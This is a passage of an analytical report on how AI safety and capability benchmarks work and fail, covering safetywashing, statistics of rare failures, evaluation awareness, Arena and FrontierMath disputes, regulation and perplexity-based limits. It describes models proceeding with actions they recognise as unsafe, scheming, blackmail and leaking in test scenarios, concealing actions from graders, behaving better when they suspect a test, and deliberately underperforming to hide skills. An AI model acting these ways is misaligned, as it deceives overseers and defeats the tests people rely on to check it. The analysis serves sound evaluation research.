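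Llama's good score may partly reflect a lack of skill. AgentHarm's main score depends on how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Researchers behind another benchmark call this "security by incompetence". A model that is safe only for this reason would become more dangerous as its skills improved.

The study also shows how easily a correlation based on a few models can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64). Among all 18, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

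These benchmarks can disagree without any of them being faulty, because refusing a harmful request, ignoring a malicious email and recognising another agent's mistake are different behaviours, and a model may be good at only one of them. So a company can't use one score as a general measure of safety. It has to decide which behaviour matters for its purpose and test that.

### When a safety score mostly measures ability

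A benchmark may carry the label "safety" and still mainly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that word for presenting improvements in ability as progress on safety. They proposed a test with three steps:

1. Collect the scores of a group of models on ordinary ability benchmarks, and put the scores on a common scale. For language, the researchers used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU.
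2. Find the weighted combination of these scores that varies most between models, known as the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its ability score. In the study, this single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. Rank the models by ability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The researchers adjusted every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer behaviour. A correlation near 100% therefore means more capable models almost always score as safer, and a negative correlation means they tend to score as less safe.

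| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting round its refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

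For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were as strongly correlated with general ability as an ordinary ability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem.

The pattern in the table makes sense because ETHICS tests whether a model knows what behaviour is acceptable, while MACHIAVELLI records what it does when unethical behaviour would help it win. Agents, like people, can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. In several of the benchmarks in Li and colleagues' survey, some agents recognised an action as unsafe but went ahead.

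The choice of metric can also turn a safety test into an ability test. Suppose model A is 95% confident in every answer and right 95% of the time, while model B is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Confidence matches accuracy in both models, so both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, another common measure for which lower is better, adds a term that depends on accuracy. That term is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for model A and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for model B, so model A scores about five times better even though the two are equally well calibrated. In the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, compared with 20.1% for calibration error.

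An improvement on a benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be valuable. People are better off with a model that states fewer falsehoods, even if it improved only because it was larger. But the correlation is a reason not to credit the developer's safety work for the improvement. It doesn't establish what caused the improvement, since developers may also have given their most capable models the most safety training. A low correlation only means that the benchmark measures something other than general ability, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show that the benchmark is good, since a test that assigned scores at random would also have a low correlation.

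Later work supports the distinction between knowledge and behaviour but shows that the correlation test can be unstable. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between MMLU scores and balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records. The correlation between MMLU scores and the share of harmless records that models recognised was 0.16. This second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models, so the same analysis of those models alone would have reached the opposite conclusion.

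Tests of actual behaviour have found either no clear relationship between ability and good behaviour or a negative one. *PropensityBench* reports that general ability was largely unrelated to the tendency to use dangerous tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models, was also one of the most likely to use them, while Claude Sonnet 4 was also very capable but much less likely to. In fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information, Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge behaved somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.44). Developers therefore can't expect these tendencies to disappear as models become more capable.

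A safety score can also reward a model that shows no judgement at all. R-Judge's main metric, F1, combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records it catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be:

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

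Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, even though they distinguished safe from unsafe records to some degree. Balanced accuracy doesn't have this flaw, because the same program would score 0.5, no better than guessing.

### What 210 safety benchmarks have in common

The wider field of safety testing concentrates on known problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only risks their makers had defined in advance, such as biased answers or known tricks for getting round refusals. Another 33 tested for new forms of familiar risks. Only two were designed to reveal risks nobody had foreseen.

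This imbalance is partly unavoidable, because a benchmark's makers have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Exploring a model's behaviour without a fixed list of failures can reveal unexpected problems, but the results of two such explorations may not be comparable. Developers need both methods, and a benchmark can include a problem only after someone has found it.

The format of the tests is a greater obstacle to testing for loss of control. In 143 of the benchmarks (68%), the model gets one message and gives one reply. That is enough to test for an insulting answer, but testing whether a model resists correction requires a longer interaction, in which somebody tries to stop the model while it is pursuing a goal. In a single exchange, a tester can at most ask the model how it would behave, and its answer may not match what it does.

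Scoring is often just as limited. Pass-or-fail rates were the main or only measure in 166 benchmarks (79%), and only 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones. On the others, an agent that sends one unnecessary email can get the same score as one that deletes a customer's database.

Yu and colleagues found candidate benchmarks by searching for papers with words such as "safety", "fairness" and "privacy", and stopped adding more once new ones revealed no further patterns. The 210 benchmarks are therefore not a random sample, and many have little to do with loss of control. Yu and colleagues describe the exact counts as indicative, but the selection alone is unlikely to explain percentages as high as 79% and 81%.

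The rate of harm in use depends on how often people make each kind of request, as well as on the model's failure rate in tests. Claude 3 Haiku refused test requests at similar rates for sexual content (80.6%) and for violence or extremism (84.8%). But in a collection of real conversations, sexual content made up 5.93% of queries, compared with 0.79% for violence or extremism. Multiplying each share by the rate at which the model failed to refuse gives an estimate of how often it would comply: about 1.15% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence or extremism, a tenfold difference. These are the figures in the paper's appendix; its main table mixes up the two categories.

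The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts. It also requires an estimate of how often the tested situation occurs. Chat logs can provide one for requests about violence, but there is little comparable data on how often agents have the chance to disable a monitor or copy themselves.

### What zero failures can establish

Suppose a developer puts an agent in 3,000 situations where it could disable the software that monitors it, and the agent never does. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

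(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, but not lower ones. For other test sizes, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The last column below is calculated for an agent used widely enough to meet this situation 100,000 times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures per day at that rate |
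|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | One every ten days |

If the true rate of the behaviour were one in a million, 3,000 trials would have only a 0.3% chance of revealing it. Running 3 million trials at $2 each would cost $6 million, and the developer would have to repeat them for the next model.

Tests of rare behaviour are therefore likely to leave good models tied from the start. If one agent fails once in 10,000 trials and another once in 10 million, both will probably complete 3,000 trials without failing. The ten models that scored zero on InjecAgent had only 50 trials each, so by the survey's confidence intervals, any of them could have a failure rate of up to 7%.

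The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same situation often aren't, as with METR's tasks. If a developer reached 3,000 trials by running 30 situations 100 times each, and the agent's behaviour depended entirely on the situation, the test would amount to 30 trials. The highest plausible rate would then be about 9.5%, almost a hundred times higher than with 3,000 independent trials. In practice, it would usually fall between the two.

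Grading mistakes weaken the result further. If the grader (the program or model that reads the records) misses 20% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 800. That is a small change, but an agent that conceals its actions could make the grader miss far more.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to situations like those in the test. In the scheming experiments, the rate was 3% without one tool and 59% with it. A developer who tested only the version without the tool could have run a million trials without discovering the higher rate, because more trials reduce the role of luck but don't cover situations the test leaves out.

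Testers can also search for situations that provoke bad behaviour. This finds rare failures with far fewer trials, and each failure found gives the developer something to fix. But it doesn't estimate how often the failures would happen in use, because the testers chose the situations to provoke them. If the testers find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how skilled they were and how long they looked.

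### When a model suspects that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It can undermine even a large and varied set of trials, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will get misleadingly good results. This is the usual concern when testing a tendency. Tests of ability are less affected because a model can't display a skill it doesn't have, though it could hide a skill by deliberately doing badly.

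By late 2026, the newest models often raised the possibility that they were being tested. In an AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and said that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

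Suppose the model suspects a test in 95% of the 3,000 trials in the example. Only the other 150 trials then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. If none of those 150 contains a failure, the highest plausible failure rate in that situation is about 1 in 50 (2%), instead of 1 in 1,000.

This is the pessimistic case, because a model may mention that a situation looks artificial and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. Testers could compare its behaviour with and without signs of suspicion, but they would have little to compare if it is nearly always suspicious. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it, so the cases that seem free of suspicion may not be.

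It also matters how often the model suspects it is being tested during real use. If it treated every conversation as a possible test, its test results might be a good guide to its ordinary behaviour. The results are most misleading if the model can reliably tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each. A high rate of suspicion during tests is a reason to doubt the results, but it isn't evidence that the model is hiding anything.

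For these reasons, pre-release tests can't provide all the evidence about a model's tendencies. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes them as one part of oversight, along with monitoring models during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring covers the situations that users actually create, and enough of them that rare behaviour may appear. But it detects a problem only once the model can already do damage, and someone still has to decide which of millions of actions were harmful.

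## What benchmark builders, AI companies and governments gain

Some benchmarks are too expensive or difficult to build, but people still choose which of the others to build, use and report. Academics can gain publications and citations from a benchmark. AI companies gain publicity, evaluation firms and data suppliers gain customers, and governments gain evidence for their decisions. None of these groups necessarily gains the most from a benchmark that tests a neglected ability.

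### Academics and shared datasets

A researcher with a new method usually has to show that it beats earlier ones. This is easiest on a benchmark that earlier papers used, because reviewers know it and scores for comparison already exist. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how far research on 133 tasks had concentrated on a few datasets between 2015 and 2020. It used records from Papers With Code, a website that tracked which datasets each machine-learning paper used.

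Their measure was the Gini coefficient, better known from studies of income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. If xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset i, n the number of datasets and x̄ the average number of uses, then:

G = [n / (n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The factor in square brackets corrects for small samples. If papers use a task's five datasets 57, 19, 14, 7 and 3 times, the coefficient is 0.60, which was the median across research tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 in five years.

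Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks even though datasets made for their own task existed. In the median task, people working on that task had created 62.5% of the datasets, yet papers used datasets from other tasks 57.8% of the time. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

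Some concentration is useful, because models are comparable only if people test them on the same datasets. The pattern was weaker in language research, where papers in the median task borrowed datasets 27.4% of the time and concentration rose more slowly. The study is therefore better evidence about the history of machine learning than about today's language models.

Some newer evidence points the other way. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examines models that analyse data about the Earth, such as satellite images. The three most popular benchmarks account for only 10.6% of evaluations, and the rest are spread over 398 others. In 2022 there were 13 benchmarks that only a single paper used, compared with 98 in 2025, and 35% of papers use none of the ten most popular benchmarks. Researchers still can't tell which model is best, because too few papers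 report scores on the same benchmarks.

A new benchmark therefore earns its makers a paper but not necessarily any users. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 benchmarks for language-model safety to find what attracts users, with citations per day as a rough measure of adoption. Adoption correlated with the h-index (a measure of career citations) of the most prominent author, at 0.71. Benchmarks with code that ran also had more citations than those with no available code, but code quality made no clear difference.

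That suggests researchers prefer tests they can run without much trouble. Only 39% of the 31 benchmarks ran without modification, and getting one to run took the testers about two hours on average. But Chu and colleagues didn't compare the price of running each benchmark, so the study is weak evidence that researchers favour cheaper tests. It also can't show whether prominent authors attract citations through their reputation or by making better benchmarks. The benchmark papers weren't clearly cited more than 382 other papers on the same safety topics, so citations don't seem to give researchers a special reason to build a benchmark rather than, say, propose a new defence.

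### Academic tests of outdated models

Even where a good benchmark exists, the published results may describe models that few people would still choose. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

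The median paper was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, 12.63 points separate GPT-3.5 Turbo from the original GPT-4. The lag grew by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026. The lag was largest in education, at 12.63 points, and smallest in scientific reasoning, at 3.09.

The size of the gap is uncertain because few papers say when testing took place. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scorable model, the median was 3.52. The typical academic test is behind under every assumption, but the gap may be only a third of the headline figure.

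The study didn't test why researchers use old models, but limited budgets and slow projects are plausible reasons. Papers with negative conclusions didn't use significantly weaker models than papers with positive ones, which is some evidence against the possibility that some researchers pick weak models because failures make good papers.

Readers can easily miss the lag, because an estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A hospital manager who reads that "AI" fails at a diagnostic task may be reading about a two-year-old model.

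### AI companies choose which scores to publish

A company releasing a model wants to show that the model beats its predecessor and its rivals. It can't do this with a saturated benchmark, which leaves too little room for improvement. Companies therefore have a commercial reason, as well as scientific ones, to change benchmarks often.

AI companies often change the benchmarks they report. Dong and colleagues studied 57 model cards from seven companies and found that only about a third of a card's agent results were comparable with those of the company's previous flagship model. The last of these cards to include SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026, when the top ten agents were solving 76% to 80% of its tasks.

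Companies can have reasons to drop a benchmark other than hiding poor results. SWE-bench Verified, for example, had faulty tests. But dropping benchmarks still leaves customers with few direct comparisons to show how much a new model has improved. A company could solve much of this problem by running its previous model on the new benchmark.

Companies also keep reporting some old tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of 56 benchmarks appeared in the announcements of 11 recent models. At least eight announcements included MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Three of those that included MMLU itself date from February 2026, after the best models had passed 90% on it. Three of the 11 announcements included the social-bias test BBQ, which was the only bias benchmark in two of them. The fast turnover thus seems more typical of agent benchmarks, on which companies compete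 for customers, than of tests in general.

A company can also choose which version of a model to test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

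Llama 4 was also at the centre of a dispute about Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, much like the ratings of chess players.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

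Large companies also received more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with published weights got 29.7% between them. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on the data can therefore help a model answer questions like Arena's, but the experiment doesn't show how much any company used it.

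Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that had submitted its own models and complained that the site showed them too rarely, and they disclosed this. Their connection to Cohere gave them a reason to look for unfairness, but it doesn't undermine the count of private versions.

The sharpest technical disagreement is about how much private testing raises a score. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the score by about 100 rating points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal of that simulation, puts the gain at about a tenth of that or less, based on simulating many identical versions.

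The two results depend on how much the versions differ. If ratings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 20 averages about 1.87σ above the mean. A gain of 100 points therefore requires a σ of about 54 points.

Luck alone produces much less variation. Suppose each version gets 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known. The standard error of its win rate is 0.5/√2000, or 1.1 percentage points. Each percentage point is worth about 7 points on the usual rating scale, so σ is about 8 points, and the best of 20 identical versions would look about 15 points better than it is. Another 2,000 votes for that version would halve this overestimate.

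The rebuttal is therefore right about luck. But a company has little reason to submit 20 identical versions. It may try different styles of answer, and if visitors really prefer one, new votes won't remove that style's advantage. The company has then learned what Arena's visitors like, which may or may not make the model more useful.

Arena replied that any company may test several versions and that the selection bias fades quickly as new votes arrive. It promised that if more than ten versions had been in testing at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes. It had also said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that Arena's publication rule misses the main problem, because a company can still try dozens of versions, release the winner and leave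 the other scores unpublished. The provisional label addresses lucky scores but not this kind of tuning.

People also disagree about whether the votes measure quality. Surge AI checked 500 of them and disagreed with 52%, arguing that visitors reward answers that look impressive even when they are wrong. Random votes would produce about as much disagreement if there were no ties. If Surge AI's sample and judgements were sound, this would be strong evidence against relying on the votes, but the company sells expert-written data and benefits when people distrust public votes.

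### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. The benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, had kept the problems unpublished so that models couldn't train on them. Fortune (2025) later reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

A contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that people who worked on the problems should have known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organisation had made a mistake by not being more open, and that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admits that even the first public announcement of the partnership didn't explain OpenAI's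 access to the data or who owned it. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders had no way to check at the time. Models have since solved research problems that had no known answers, so leaked answers can't explain those results. Epoch AI has also committed to telling contributors and the public about industry funding and data access from the start.

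The arrangement also shows how company money can affect which tasks benchmarks cover. OpenAI's funding helped create a hard test, and the company later commissioned even harder problems. But a company that pays for a benchmark can choose its subject, and OpenAI chose one in which a program can check the answers.

### Do coding benchmarks follow the money?

Companies sell coding tools, and the people who build AI models are programmers. Commercial demand, rather than easy automatic checking, could therefore explain the surplus of software benchmarks. We can compare the two explanations by looking at other fields, although the demand entries in this table are rough judgements.

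| Work | Cheap to check automatically? | Commercial demand | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Mostly | Large | Many |
| Advanced mathematics | Yes, with an answer key or formal proof | Small | Many |
| Management and law | Rarely | Potentially large | Few |
| Engineering design | Often | Potentially large | Few |

Mathematics is the best evidence that tasks get more benchmarks when their answers are easy to check. Few customers need a model that can solve research problems in mathematics, yet the subject has had a long series of benchmarks. Management is evidence against demand as the main cause, since it has few benchmarks even though the combined earnings of American managers are more than twice those of computer and mathematical workers.

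Neither case is decisive. Solving a famous mathematical problem brings a company publicity, which has commercial value even if nobody buys the proof. Total pay measures only the potential market for an AI manager. Companies can sell coding tools today, so they have a more immediate reason to benchmark them.

Ease of checking can't fully explain where benchmarks are plentiful, because engineering design has few even though its results can be checked. Demand, or benchmark builders' familiarity with programming, may explain why software is so far ahead of other checkable work. Checkability and demand also reinforce each other, since training on checkable code makes models better products. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the possibility, still to be investigated, that developers of open-weight models, who have smaller budgets, concentrate on a few areas such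 as coding and neglect others of high economic value.

On balance, ease of checking is a better explanation than demand for which subjects have many benchmarks, though demand may explain why software has the most. Comparing the dates of new benchmarks with sales of AI tools in each field would be a stronger test.

### Who pays evaluators and data suppliers

Organisations that evaluate models often need money or access from the companies they judge. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, point out that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when a developer pays them or buys other services from them. An evaluator may also depend on a developer for early access to a model, and could lose that access after a harsh report. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover access to models, payment that depends on results,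 and when an evaluator should withdraw.

Grants avoid some of these conflicts. Epoch AI lists about $48 million in grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Only $70,000 of this was specifically for a benchmark, to improve FrontierMath. Most of the rest was general support, which lets Epoch AI choose many of its own subjects, though it depends heavily on one funder.

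It has used some of that freedom to build tests that a developer would have less reason to buy. EBR-bench, for example, measures whether a model improves with experience by having it play a long, campaign-style board game repeatedly. Models play reasonably well at first but have so far shown little or no improvement. Learning is one of the abilities that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider poorly tested.

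Data suppliers sell expert-written tasks and answers to AI developers, so they benefit if customers believe that good evaluation needs scarce experts. Esposito (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, makes a careful case that as models improve, only the hardest items still separate them, and that only highly skilled people can write those items. Esposito supports this with data on over 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that supplies expert labour. The reasoning fits what happens when tests saturate, but data from one platform can't show how scarce suitable experts are in general.

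A supplier that publishes a benchmark and also sells training data has another possible conflict of interest. Its customers may do well on the benchmark because they bought similar material from it. The supplier could reduce this risk by disclosing which developers are its customers and whether the same experts wrote the benchmark and the training tasks.

Keeping test questions private is a common defence against gaming, but it may not work for every benchmark. Dave and colleagues simulated six AI companies deciding how to spend their budgets under the influence of customers, funders, a regulator and 13 benchmarks. Keeping questions private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis for others to test, because the result depends partly on their assumptions about companies and customers.

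All these organisations also get little reward for evaluation work itself. In his October 2026 review of the benchmarking industry, Lambert thinks people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is. A developer can justify spending heavily to raise a score because a better model brings in revenue. The maker of an independent test earns no comparable income when the test proves informative.

### Prizes, grants and public testing

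Funders have changed the habits of AI researchers before. Government agencies introduced benchmarking to machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when funding and interest had collapsed. As Koch and colleagues describe, the agencies wanted to know more accurately what their grants were achieving. Benchmarks later became the field's main way of judging research.

Modern prizes can attract people quickly, but they don't always fill gaps. Specialists competing for the Humanity's Last Exam prizes wrote more questions with definite answers, which were already common. Google's contest was better suited to filling gaps because it asked for tests of neglected abilities such as learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues say they are also working with academics on tests with private questions.

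A prize pays for creating a test, but the test's usefulness depends on people running it on new models for years. Koch and colleagues found that researchers created plenty of new datasets, but others used them less than the established ones. They doubt that rewarding dataset work, as the NeurIPS conference does with a special track, will be enough to broaden the range of datasets researchers use. They recommend substantial funding for people at less wealthy institutions. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that grants cover the cost of testing current models, but they don't estimate how much this would reduce the lag.

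Public testing bodies are the clearest evidence that funding can change which tests get built. The UK's AI Security Institute built its own cyber ranges and RealityTest, and it can keep running such tests whether or not academics adopt them or companies report them. But these tests cover security and safety, which governments already regard as their responsibility. Tests of management, teaching and negotiation have no equally obvious public sponsor.

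### What laws and voluntary commitments require

Rules could create demand for missing tests. Dave and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to use standardised protocols to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The accompanying code of practice lists some capabilities that popular benchmarks don't test at all.

American state laws focus more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and give them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar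 on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The voluntary commitments of 2026 also mostly concern organisation. Six companies agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, promises outside testing only "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

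These duties leave companies and auditors largely free to choose which tests to use. The cheapest response is to reuse existing benchmarks, as INSAIT and its partners did for the EU's law. Auditors might instead find those tests inadequate and pay for better ones. Most of the audit requirements haven't taken effect yet, so it is too early to know which will happen.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI progress

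A score would matter far more if it decided whether a company could build a stronger model. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

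Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece, and at each point the tester records the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. For N pieces with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives four successive pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely pieces. A lower perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would set a perplexity that models may not go below without further safeguards.

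Perplexity needs no expert graders or answer keys, because the text itself supplies the answers. It also varies continuously, so it can show small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

Even so, a rule would have to define perplexity carefully. Suppose two models each give a passage a total probability of 1/2⁶⁰, but one divides the passage into 30 pieces and the other into 20. They predict the passage equally well, yet their perplexities are 4 and 8. Measuring uncertainty per character would solve this problem, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

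Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's figures on the measure and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is especially serious. Reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks rather than accurate prediction of text, so a company close to the limit could use it to make a model much better at programming or hacking while hardly changing the model's perplexity. Anthropic has an interest in how the limit works, because it competes with OpenAI and would be subject to the limit too, but the objection doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

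A limit would also reverse the usual reason for gaming a test. Companies now gain from looking as capable as possible, so evaluators worry about leaked answers and training for the test. Under a limit, a company could gain from making its model look worse, for example by training it to predict the chosen kind of text badly while keeping its other skills. To detect whether a model's perplexity understated its ability, outside testers would need tests of what it can do and access to it at several stages of training.
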